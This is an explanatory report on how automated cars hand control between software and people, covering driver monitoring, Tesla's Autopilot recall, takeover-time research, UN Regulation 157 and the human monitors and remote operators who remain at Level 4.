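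The IIHS, which is funded by American insurers, published its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards in March 2024. Of the 14 systems covered, it rated one acceptable, two marginal and eleven poor. Its tests check, among other things, whether the system detects a hand holding a phone-shaped object and whether it registers a weight on the wheel as a hand. A good rating would show that the safeguards work as specified, but not that they prevent crashes. Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, has its own ratings, and the NTSB notes that the two organisations have rated some of the same vehicles differently.

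### The Autopilot recall

The largest attempt to improve supervision in cars already on the road is Tesla's recall of December 2023. It followed an NHTSA investigation that reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023, as InsideEVs reported. In 59 of the crashes the driver had at least five seconds to react, and in 19 of those at least ten, according to a news report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot had high control authority but weak controls on its use. The way it steered encouraged drivers to trust it, and it did too little to check that they were still involved.

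Tesla acknowledged in its recall report that the controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". It sent out a software update with five changes:

- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the stalk, and switches off cruise control as well as steering if the driver overrides the steering by accident;
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways;
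- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on;
- a one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera;
- larger and higher-placed warnings on the Model 3 and Model Y.

In the Key Largo case, George McGee could restore Autopilot soon after a strikeout, and the suspension addresses that gap. Under the new rule, his 23 strikeouts would have left him without Autopilot for several weeks.

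NHTSA doubted that the update was enough and opened a query into it in April 2024. Its *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal collisions with something in the car's path, six were losses of control on slippery roads, and five followed an accidental steering override that left cruise control running. The optional setting would have changed how the car behaved in the last five, but Tesla had left it off by default in cars already sold, and drivers could switch it on and off while driving.

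The agency's test centre also tested cars with the cabin camera covered, before and after the update, and found no difference in when the warnings began. This matters more for drivers who deliberately defeat the monitoring than for ordinary inattentive drivers.

Twenty crashes do not show that the update failed, because comparing crash rates requires the distance driven with and without it. NHTSA asked Tesla for those figures by week. If Tesla's answers were public, researchers could use them for one of the few direct tests of whether stricter monitoring reduces crashes. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) records that 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars (98.8%) had received the update by January 2026. The query into the update's adequacy appears to be still open in late 2026.

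### What crash figures show

The most careful comparisons have found no safety benefit from Level 2 beyond that of simpler features. A 2024 IIHS study by Jessica Cicchino compared Nissan and BMW cars that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models equipped only with crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. After adjusting for differences such as headlight quality, the study found that the Level 2 cars did not crash less often. The IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, likewise found no convincing extra reduction in insurance claims. The NTSB sees these findings as growing evidence that Level 2 is a convenience feature rather than a safety feature.

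The studies would have had difficulty detecting a modest benefit or harm because they compare cars with and without the system, rather than kilometres driven with it on and off. If owners use the system for a tenth of their driving, and it prevents a fifth of the crashes that would otherwise happen during that driving, total crashes fall by about 2%. The cars dated from 2013 to 2019, so the results provide little evidence about software that now drives through cities.

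Manufacturers have better data but publish flattering summaries of it. Tesla executives have said that FSD is up to ten times safer than a human driver. According to Carscoops, a Reuters investigation found that Tesla had compared crashes severe enough to deploy an airbag in its own cars with all crashes in the United States, including minor ones. If, for example, one crash in five deployed an airbag, this method would make one of two identical groups of cars look five times safer than the other. Tesla also compared its cars with the average American vehicle, which is much older and lacks recent safety features. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA whether it had examined the claim or requested the data behind it.

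Even a fair comparison would measure the software and the driver together. In the formula, a low crash rate can come from a small f or a large c, so it would not show that the software could drive safely alone. Drivers also tend to take over when the road becomes difficult, so the automation drives the easier kilometres.

Federal crash reports have a different problem, because they depend on manufacturers finding out about crashes. Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain serious crashes if a Level 2 system was in use within the preceding 30 seconds. Tesla had filed 2,439 reports by December 2025, about 85% of the total. It learned of 83% of the incidents it reported from crash data that its cars transmit automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a post on an owners' forum two weeks afterwards, and of the Philadelphia crash from an NTSB call about a month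 afterwards. More than half of the 2023 model-year vehicles from nine other large carmakers had lane centring, so those carmakers' low counts probably reflect missing reports as well as safer systems or less use.

The 30-second rule also covers very different kinds of crashes. *Preliminary NTSB findings* (McClenagan, 2026) reports that the driver in the Katy crash had overridden the automation. A database entry showing that a system was engaged doesn't show whether the driver had overridden it or was waiting for the car to brake.

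Redactions remove much of the detail that could distinguish such cases. Manufacturers may ask NHTSA to withhold the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. Tesla has routinely done so, and the three fatal crashes that Hill and Parkinson described in November 2026 raised the same difficulty. Companies have a legitimate interest in protecting their designs. But without the software version, outside researchers cannot compare crashes before and after an update, so they cannot tell whether worse supervision has offset better software.

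## Handing control back to the driver

A Level 3 driver is allowed to look away from the road, so a takeover request has to come early enough for the driver to get ready. A Level 2 system does not guarantee that time and may request a takeover only when hard braking is already necessary, as in UCA-18.

### From the request to a steady car

Suppose a driver is watching a film on a phone at 110 km/h when the car approaches roadworks and issues a takeover request. The driver has to notice the request, look up, work out what is happening on the road, choose a response, carry it out and steady the car.

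A driver watching a video on a phone can easily miss a request to take over if it appears only as a symbol on the dashboard. A sound or a vibrating seat works wherever the driver is looking. If the request does not seem urgent, a driver who notices it may still finish watching the scene before looking up.

A driver can look up in a moment, but regaining awareness of the situation takes longer because the windscreen shows only part of it. A car approaching from behind in the next lane at 160 km/h gains about 42 metres in three seconds on a car travelling at 110 km/h. A driver who looks only ahead may understand the roadworks but not know about the approaching car. The driver then has to choose between braking and changing lane, and under pressure may take the first option that comes to mind.

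To act, the driver must put down the phone and get both hands and feet into position. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which moving the arms to the controls took longer than perceiving and understanding the request. A driver in a hurry can also hit the wrong pedal, and one who has not steered for half an hour may turn the wheel too far, then overcorrect.

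### How long drivers take

Researchers usually measure takeover time, which runs from the request to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. If there is no request, it runs from the event that requires a response. Zhang and colleagues combined 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. A car at 130 km/h covers 98 metres in that time.

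The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, largely because the tasks differed so much. In one experiment, participants braked for a conspicuous red stop sign in 0.87 seconds. In another, participants took almost 20 seconds to respond to a request that counted down from 60.

The table gives average differences between pairs of conditions within the same experiments. Each figure marked with an asterisk comes from five or fewer experiments.

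| Condition | Change in mean takeover time | Distance at 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| More time available before the limit | +1.35 s | 49 m further |
| Device held in the hand | +1.33 s | 48 m further |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert* | +1.19 s | 43 m further |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s | 18 m further |
| Visual task with the hands free | +0.29 s | 10 m further |
| Driver able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s | 20 m less |
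| Request given, compared with none | −0.58 s | 21 m less |
| Second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 s | 36 m less |
| Sound or vibration, compared with a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s | 51 m less |

It is uncertain how much holding a device slows a takeover. When Zhang and colleagues used a statistical model to control for other differences between experiments, holding a device added only about 0.6 seconds to a typical takeover. With both methods, however, the estimated delay is longer than for a visual task that leaves the driver's hands free.

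Drivers respond later when they have more time available, which researchers call the time budget, because they can use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat. A review by Eriksson and Stanton, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, found mean takeover times of 1.14 seconds with a 3-second budget and 3.04 seconds with a 7-second budget. Drivers with the longer budget acted 1.9 seconds later on average but still had 2.1 more seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

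The meta-analysis measured only takeover time, although Liang (2025) credits it with showing that longer time budgets also improve takeover performance. The evidence on performance comes from other work that the meta-analysis cites, including Radlmayr and Bengler's review of eleven studies, which found better takeovers with longer budgets. In several experiments with short budgets, drivers responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

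### The slowest drivers

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator experiment in which drivers took over without time pressure. The 26 participants either monitored the automation or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. Reading made their responses slower and more variable. According to Eureka, an engineering magazine, takeovers at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car travels about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds.

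That driver may have been able to respond much sooner, since nothing in the scenario required a faster response. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that a limit of ten seconds is too short. It does support the advice in the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that designers should consider the range of takeover times as well as the average.

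The average takeover time is a poor guide to how many drivers respond too slowly. Suppose takeover times follow a log-normal distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of slow drivers, with a mean of 3 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. About one driver in 370 would then miss a 10-second limit. If an absorbing task doubled both the mean and the standard deviation, about one in 11 would miss it, roughly 35 times as many.

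These values are invented, but Zhang and colleagues did find that takeover times varied more in conditions where the average was longer (a correlation of 0.82). They warn that their data cannot establish a safe time budget, because crashes may come from extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Earlier reviews did give figures. Radlmayr and Bengler considered less than 7 seconds insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues thought 10 seconds adequate. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a buffer of 8 to 10 seconds as enough for a comfortable takeover.

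### What takeover time leaves out

The steps of a takeover overlap. A driver can grip the wheel out of habit while still looking at a phone, or steer before checking the next lane. Hands on the wheel show that the driver has reached the controls, but the driver may have barely begun to regain awareness of the road.

Experiments usually measure a takeover by the driver's response time, which does not show whether the response was safe. Many stop timing when the driver has turned the steering wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal by 10%. A startled driver who swerves into an occupied lane after one second therefore scores better than one who checks the mirror and brakes after three. Timing also ends before the driver has steadied the car.

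Only five of the 129 experiments used real cars. Participants in a simulator face no physical danger, so they may respond more slowly than they would on the road. Other features of the experiments make the published takeover times too short. Most experiments tested the same people in more than one condition, and people get faster with practice. The averages also exclude participants who never responded, because they had no takeover time.

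These errors work in opposite directions, so adding a fixed amount to the 2.72 seconds would not correct it. The comparisons are more reliable than the absolute times. Holding a phone probably delays drivers on a real motorway too, even if not by 1.33 seconds.

### Tongling, 2025

A crash in China shows how a fast takeover can still fail. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Tongling, Anhui province, and caught fire. Three university students died, Shen reported in *Xiaomi SU7 crash sparks fire, kills three*. The car was using Navigate on Autopilot, a driver assistance feature that manages speed, lane changes and motorway ramps. Roadworks had diverted traffic into the opposite lane, Zhu reported in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

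Gizmochina (2025) published the timeline Xiaomi drew up from the car's data. The last row comes from KrASIA's *Three dead in SU7 crash*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Navigate on Autopilot switched on; speed 116 km/h |
| 22:44:24 | System detects an obstacle, warns the driver and starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes over, turns the wheel 22° to the left and applies the brake at 31% |
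| 22:44:26 | Steering changes to 1° to the right |
| About three seconds after the takeover | Car hits the barrier at 97 km/h |

The driver responded in about a second, well under the average in the experiments, yet the car lost only 19 km/h before the impact. If the impact came three seconds after the takeover, the car travelled about 89 metres in that time, and stopping within that distance would have taken steady braking of 5.8 m/s². This is hard braking, but most cars can manage it on a dry road. The published times are in whole seconds, though, so the interval may have been closer to two seconds. In that case the car travelled 59 metres, and stopping would have taken braking of 8.8 m/s², near the limit of the tyres.

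The driver also had to recognise an unfamiliar diversion at night and decide whether to brake or steer. Fortune (2025) reported that warnings earlier in the drive suggest the driver's hands had been off the wheel at some point. Those warnings do not show where the driver was looking when the final warning came. The data are Xiaomi's own, and the city set up a separate investigation.

Chinese regulators were finalising stricter safety rules for driver assistance by July 2025, according to the OECD's AI incident database entry *Fatal Xiaomi SU7 Crash Prompts China to Tighten Assisted-Driving AI Regulations* (2025). Better monitoring might keep a driver's hands on the wheel, but it would not lengthen the time between the warning and the collision with the barrier. That time depended on how far ahead the system recognised the obstacle. The SU7 Standard relied on cameras and had no lidar, but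 the published data do not show that lidar would have detected the barrier sooner.

### The ten-second wait in UN Regulation 157

A Level 3 system must give the driver much more time to take over. The main international rules for such systems are in UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It governs the automated lane keeping that Monkhouse analysed. An amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must be able to change lane by itself if it has to stop because the driver has not responded.

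The system first has to check that someone is available to take over. If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unbuckles the seat belt, it must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request. It must also detect at least two signs of availability within the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. If it does not, it warns the driver immediately and issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warnings.

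If a driver falls asleep just after the last positive check, 30 seconds can pass before the warning, 15 more before the demand and at least another 10 before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h, the car covers 2 kilometres in those 55 seconds. This is acceptable only if the automation can handle whatever happens on the way.

The timing of a transition demand depends on what triggers it. For a planned event, such as the driver's motorway exit, the system must issue the demand early enough to stop the car before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. The regulation's examples of unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and a load falling from a lorry, like the crate in the motorway example.

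The table follows an unanswered demand at a constant 130 km/h until the car starts to brake.

| Time after the demand | What the system does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Gives a visual signal with a sound or vibration, suspends films and other activities on the car's own screens, and keeps driving | 0 m |
| By 4 s | Makes the warning more insistent and adds a physical signal, such as vibration or a tug of the brakes | 144 m |
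| From 10 s | May begin the minimum risk manoeuvre | 361 m |
| About 19 s | Reaches a standstill, if it brakes at 4 m/s² | 524 m |

The regulation calls the automatic stop a minimum risk manoeuvre. The system switches on the hazard lights and normally aims to brake no harder than 4 m/s². It stops in the safest place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its current lane. After the stop, the driver cannot reactivate the system without switching the car off and on again.

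The system has to keep driving throughout those ten seconds, so the driver does not need to avoid a crash during that time. The system must be able to stop for a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane without help. In Tongling, the car was already slowing for an obstacle when the driver had to take over. A ten-second margin at the same speed would have given the driver 322 metres to prepare.

If a collision is imminent, the system performs an emergency manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. The regulation defines an imminent collision as one that braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. At 130 km/h, a collision with a stationary obstacle is imminent when the obstacle is within about 130 metres. The system may brake as hard as the car can, steer around the obstacle, or do both, and it carries on driving afterwards.

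As an exception to the ten-second rule, the system may start the minimum risk manoeuvre immediately if the automation or the car has a severe failure. The regulation allows for the fact that the system may then be unable to meet all of its requirements, but the system must still aim to hand over safely. Drivers may therefore get the least help when they have had no time to prepare.

### How the driver takes control

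During a transition demand, the driver can switch the system off by taking hold of the wheel if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive. It can do this by checking whether the driver is looking mainly at the road ahead, is looking at the mirrors, or is making head movements directed mainly at the driving task. This is better than checking the hands alone, though it has the same limits as camera monitoring at Level 2.

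The driver can also override the system by steering harder. The required force and duration depend partly on whether the driver appears attentive, so a distracted driver may have to steer harder or for longer. This makes the system less likely than one with a single fixed threshold to treat an accidental knock as an override or to ignore a deliberate swerve. In an emergency manoeuvre, the system may delay handing over control until the danger has passed. It may also weaken or suppress any driver input that would cause an imminent collision.

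Two other rules address errors that occur with Level 2 systems. Pressing the accelerator beyond a set threshold must start a transition demand, but in Key Largo, McGee's Tesla continued steering while his foot on the accelerator suppressed the brakes. When the driver switches the system off, it must not switch to another mode that continuously steers or controls speed. Two of the Gothenburg drivers had expected it to do so, and the rule at least makes the outcome the same in every approved car. The car may still provide some corrective steering, which it gradually reduces while the driver gets used to steering again.

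### The dispute over Level 3

Some researchers think no set of warnings can fix the basic idea of Level 3. Toshiyuki Inagaki and Thomas Sheridan criticised SAE's definition because it relies on the user responding appropriately to a takeover request, which the user may be unable to do in the time available.

Bobbie Seppelt and Trent Victor, who also led the Volvo test-track experiments, proposed recognising only two arrangements. In shared driving, the person remains involved and responsible throughout. In delegated driving, the car does the driving and does not depend on the person to intervene. This would exclude features that let people disengage but still depend on them as a fallback.

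In the launch release for its own system, BMW Group says that Level 3 driving helps improve comfort and safety. The release is advertising, but the regulation gives the claim some support because it requires an approved system to manage all situations, including failures, and to stop the car if the driver does not respond.

The British regulator accepts much of this reasoning. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* states that cars approved to Regulation 157 for use in the United Kingdom should qualify as self-driving, although the authorities decide case by case. In law, a car is driving itself if nobody is controlling it or needs to monitor it. A Level 3 car can meet this definition and still require a person ready to take over, so the legal category does not settle the dispute.

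Inagaki and Sheridan's criticism applies more strongly to the SAE definition than to cars approved under the regulation. A feature can be Level 3 under J3016 without guaranteeing a safe stop in every case. The regulation also requires an automatic stop, which brings an approved system closer to delegated driving. The remaining dispute is mainly about how safe that stop is and how well drivers take over when they do respond.

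Stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous even with hazard lights on, because the driver behind may not react, as in the BlueCruise crashes. At 130 km/h, a following driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 136 metres to stop. If one demand in 370 went unanswered, as in the calculation above, a fleet with 10,000 demands a day would make 27 automatic stops a day. The requirement to change lane should move many of these stops to the hard shoulder, but only where there is one and traffic allows it.

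The automatic stop also cannot protect against a driver who responds badly. Someone who puts down a book, grips the wheel and looks ahead may satisfy the attention check within two seconds. The system can then switch off, even if the driver has not noticed a car alongside. The regulation's ten-second minimum delays the automatic stop but does not require the driver to wait before taking control, so drivers who hurry may give up most of that margin.

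A stricter handover could keep the automation active until the driver had looked at the road for several seconds and checked the mirrors. This would reduce hasty takeovers, but it would also delay drivers who had spotted a danger the software missed. They would need a way to override the delay, and hasty drivers could use that override too.

### Why carmakers withdrew Level 3

The best-known Level 3 systems have disappeared from new cars in Germany and the United States. In Germany, only the BMW 7 Series and the Mercedes S-Class and EQS had offered Level 3 driving, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*. Mercedes had also sold its version, Drive Pilot, in the United States since late 2023. It withdrew the system there in January 2026, according to Dnistran's *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*.

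| Manufacturer | System | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Drive Pilot, up to 95 km/h in Germany | Withdrawn for now; a successor for up to 130 km/h is in development |
| BMW | Personal Pilot L3, up to 60 km/h | Dropped from the revised 7 Series; development continues |
| Stellantis | STLA AutoDrive | Shelved before reaching the market |

BMW had introduced its system in March 2024 and charged €6,000 for it. BMWBLOG reported that it did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3 °C. The 60 km/h limit largely confined it to traffic jams. A buyer who spent half an hour a week in suitable jams would pay about €58 per hour of use over four years.

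BMW's head of research and development, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). BMW still cited weak demand in November, according to Padeanu's *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving* (2026). Stellantis, which owns Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep, announced in February 2025 that its Level 3 system was ready to deploy. It then shelved the project because of costs, technical challenges and uncertain demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report.

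None of these reasons shows that drivers were failing to take over safely. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) argues that BMW's official explanation is incomplete and that the company had "managed rather than solved" the handover problem. But the consultancy also blames the price and the narrow range of conditions in which the system could be used, which would have limited sales even if every handover had gone perfectly.

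The safety margin adds to the system's cost. To give the driver ten seconds to take over, the car must be able to handle anything that may happen in that time and then stop by itself. This requires backup components and extensive testing of rare situations, and the manufacturer takes on more of the legal risk. Restricting the system to slow traffic in good weather makes the problem easier but gives customers less reason to buy it.

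WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is still developing a Level 3 system, for speeds up to 130 km/h (81 mph), alongside a driverless Level 4 system. In the meantime, it is introducing hands-free driving at up to 130 km/h on motorways, starting in Germany at the end of 2026 (Ashby (2026), in *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*). Drivers can use this system at higher speeds than Drive Pilot allowed, but they must always be ready to take over, without the ten seconds that a Level 3 system must give them.

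## Why dependence on the driver ends at Level 4

The designers of a Level 4 system must not rely on a driver to catch the software's errors, although carmakers that have replaced Level 3 with hands-free Level 2 systems still do so.

### The argument in steps

The claim that dependence on the driver ends at Level 4 follows from what each level requires of the person in the car:

1. At Level 2, the driver has to watch continuously, because the automation may make an error without warning. The safety case therefore has to argue that drivers will notice errors and correct them.
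2. At Level 3, the driver may stop watching but must respond to a takeover request or an evident failure. The safety case has to argue that drivers will do so in time.
3. At Level 4, nobody has to watch or respond, because the automation must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. The safety case may take no credit for a driver, even if one is sitting behind a steering wheel.

Fernández Llorca (2021) describes the same change in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, and at Level 3 the driver assists the system. At Level 4 the person is a passenger who decides only where to go and how to get there.

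Suppose a lorry throws mud over the forward camera of a car travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) on a motorway. A Level 2 system may switch off lane centring when it can no longer detect the lane markings, or it may miss the problem and steer by a wrong estimate of where the markings are. In both cases the driver has to notice and steer, perhaps within the 1.5 seconds that a drifting car takes to reach the edge of its lane.

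A Level 3 system issues a takeover request and keeps driving on its remaining sensors. If it gives the driver ten seconds, a car travelling at 108 km/h covers 300 metres in that time. If the driver does not respond, the system may try to stop the car, but J3016 does not require it to succeed in every case.

A Level 4 system has to finish the job. Suppose its radar can still detect a stationary vehicle 60 metres ahead, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² after a delay of half a second. The highest speed v at which it can stop within that distance satisfies

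0.5v + v² / (2 × 4) = 60

which gives 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The car has to slow to that speed, which takes 2.5 seconds, and then find a hard shoulder or an exit. During those 2.5 seconds it could avoid a stationary vehicle only by steering or by braking harder than 4 m/s². The designers have to show that this is safe enough with nobody at the wheel, or fit a second forward camera. They cannot simply switch off the faulty function, as car engineers have done since the 1990s, because no driver is ready to take over from it.

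### What the automation has to make up for

Removing the driver does not in itself make a car safer. Consider a Level 3 car that stops by itself if the driver does not respond, as UN Regulation 157 requires. Let u be the share of takeover requests that drivers leave unanswered, b the share that they answer so badly that they crash, and m the share of automatic stops that end in a crash. The number of crashes per failure is then

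Level 3 with an automatic stop: u × m + b

Level 4: m

Suppose that out of 10,000 takeover requests, drivers leave 100 unanswered, so the car stops automatically, and they answer the rest but crash in 10 of those cases. Suppose also that one automatic stop in 100 ends in a crash. The Level 3 car then has 100 × 0.01 + 10 = 11 crashes. A Level 4 car with the same stopping function would have to use it all 10,000 times and would crash 100 times. To match the Level 3 car, no more than about one in 900 of its automatic stops could end in a crash.

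These numbers are invented, but the formulas show how far an automatic stop narrows the gap between the levels. As the stop improves, the Level 4 car's crashes fall towards zero, while the Level 3 car still has at least the 10 crashes that drivers cause by taking over badly, because the automation has already handed over control when those crashes happen.

### What a level does not prove

An SAE level describes how a design is meant to divide the work, not whether the design succeeds. A company could call its system Level 4 although the car often stops in dangerous places, but the fault would lie in the company's engineering or honesty, not in the definition. The argument is therefore only that safety does not depend on a driver if the system can actually reach a minimal risk condition in every case it is supposed to handle. Few people would call a car safe if it stopped in the fast lane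 of a motorway, and Fernández Llorca lists the question of what counts as an acceptable minimal risk condition among the known gaps in J3016.

In a related objection, Koopman argues that an observer could not tell a Level 4 test car with a safety driver from a Level 2 car with a supervising driver, since in both a person watches the automation and intervenes when it goes wrong. He concludes that the difference is "essentially in the mind of the manufacturer". This is a good reason not to regulate cars by the level their makers claim. It also supports the argument about dependence, because a car that needs a safety driver still depends on a person, whatever its maker intends to build later.

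### Controllability at Levels 4 and 5

Monkhouse's thesis gives two different levels at which dependence on the driver ends. One passage says that engineers should consider shared control as a possible hazard cause until Level 4, where safety no longer relies on human oversight. Another says that controllability is relevant from Level 1 to Level 4 but not at Level 5, where the person delegates control completely.

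The two statements fit together if the first concerns driving within the operational design domain and the second concerns everything the car does. Suppose a private car has a Level 4 feature that works only on motorways. As its exit approaches, the car offers control to the driver. If the driver is asleep and doesn't respond, the car must stop somewhere safe. A driver who accepts may grip the wheel without having noticed a motorcycle alongside. The car could have stayed safe without the driver, but the takeover brings back the hazards of a hasty handover.

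A Level 5 feature has no such boundary, so it never has to offer the driver control. But it could still be fitted to a car with a steering wheel and pedals, and the owner might take over for pleasure. Handovers are impossible only in a car without manual controls.

Controllability in ISO 26262 also includes what other road users can do to avoid harm. If an empty robotaxi brakes hard for a shadow, the driver behind it still has to react. This remains true at Level 5, so engineers will need some form of controllability rating as long as automated cars share roads with people.

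### The people who remain

Companies that develop or operate Level 4 cars still employ people to watch, advise or drive them.

| Person | Task | Does avoiding a crash depend on this person? |
|---|---|---|
| Test driver in a prototype | Watches the road and takes over | Yes, throughout the drive |
| Monitor aboard an early robotaxi | Watches and intervenes | Yes, if the company relies on the monitor to catch errors |
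| Remote assistant | Answers questions from the software or suggests a path | Not for immediate responses, but wrong advice can create a hazard |
| Remote driver | Steers, accelerates and brakes over a data link | Yes, while driving |

Test drivers have the same task as Level 2 drivers and the same difficulty staying alert, as the Tempe crash showed. Supervised testing also accounts for a substantial share of recorded crashes. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 89 crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved cars operated by Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, and that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. A person was supervising the automation in 25 of them.

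Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, was involved in eight crashes in the two months after its launch in Austin, Texas. *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, a Turkish news report from Webtekno, states that the two crashes with reported injuries occurred during high-speed trials with a test driver. Four crashes during driverless service happened at about 8 km/h or less. This comparison is weak evidence about whether test drivers help, because the trials were much faster.

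### Monitors aboard robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with ordinary Model Y cars, each carrying a safety monitor. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes by January 2026. It also cited an estimate by the news site Electrek of one crash per 57,000 miles (92,000 km), nearly four times the rate for human drivers.

That comparison is too harsh, because robotaxi companies must report far more minor crashes than ordinary drivers do. EVWire reproduces the reports of 17 crashes up to March 2026, at an average speed of 5.9 mph (9.5 km/h). In one, another driver ran into the back of a Tesla waiting to turn left. IIHS examined other companies' robotaxi crashes and judged that only 22% were serious enough for a person to report to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla, about three of its 14 crashes would count, or one per 260,000 miles. The human rate implied by the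 IIHS study, which covered several cities, is about one per 250,000 miles. Three crashes are far too few to show whether Tesla's cars were better or worse than human drivers.

The figures also measure the software and the monitor together. Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans* reports that nine of the crashes happened with a monitor in every car. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many other crashes the monitors prevented, so the crash count doesn't show how the software would perform alone.

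### Remote advice

Waymo's cars have no human monitor on board in driverless service, but the software can contact a remote assistant in ambiguous situations. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars. With about 43 cars per assistant, the assistants cannot be watching every car and braking when one makes a mistake.

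The ratio does not show how often the cars need help. If a request took half a minute, 70 assistants could answer 8,400 an hour, or almost three per car. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how often people intervened and how long signals took to travel between car and assistant. In the resulting report, his office argues that using remote assistants raises serious safety concerns and questions about how autonomous the cars really are.

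An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 shows how a remote assistant's advice can create a hazard. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car approaching a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car stopped, as Texas law requires. The software then sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant in Michigan, who answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. These findings are preliminary, and the NTSB has not determined the probable cause.

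In this case the automation had acted correctly, and a human assistant's mistake reversed its decision. The assistant never touched the controls, but the car acted on the assistant's answer. The car and the assistant had different information about the same scene, as a driver and lane-centring software can, and the design gave priority to the assistant's judgment. Designers could require a second opinion before a car passes anything that might be a school bus, but this would mean longer waits.

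Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the incident is not evidence that human drivers would have done better. Assistants were also not the only weakness. A month earlier, after other Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses, the company had told NHTSA that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

Remote staff also do some of what a driver would do after a crash. In Santa Monica, California, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but still struck a child, who had minor injuries. The NTSB reported that a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. A slow or mistaken response could make an injury worse, although it would not have caused the crash.

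### Remote driving

Waymo maintains that its assistants advise and do not drive. A small exception is its American event response team, which deals with crashes and other incidents and can move a stopped car, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

Tesla's remote operators can drive the car. *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026) reports that the company told lawmakers that operators must stay under 10 mph (16 km/h) and that remote driving lets the company move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to arrive. *Tesla remote operators keep crashing its ‘Robotaxis,’ data shows* (Lambert, 2026) identifies five crashes with a remote operator in control. In July 2025, a safety monitor in Austin could not get a car to proceed. A remote operator took over, accelerated, turned left, and drove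 over a kerb into a metal fence at 8 mph (13 km/h). In August 2026, an operator in Dallas was trying to free a car from between a concrete mixer and a parked SUV when the car touched the SUV at 0.4 mph.

Lambert stresses that every remote takeover in the data ended in a collision, which is inevitable because the data consist of crash reports. Tesla's operators may have moved thousands of other cars without incident.

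The crashes show that remote driving brings back the hazards of shared control. Fernández Llorca argues that a remote driver should be treated like one in the car, which would put the vehicle at Level 3 or below while that person is driving. In the July 2025 case, control passed from the software to a remote operator while another person sat behind the wheel and might have expected the operator to stop.

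A remote driver also works with a delay. Waymo (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between a car and its American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. If Tesla's link were as fast as Waymo's American one, the picture would take 0.15 seconds to reach the operator and the command another 0.15 seconds to return. With an operator reaction time of one second, a car at 10 mph would travel 5.8 metres before it responded. At 30 metres per second it would travel 39 metres, so the speed limit keeps the effect of the delay small. The delay can hardly explain the Dallas crash, because the car moved only about 5 centimetres in 0.3 seconds. The operator more likely misjudged the gap on the screen.

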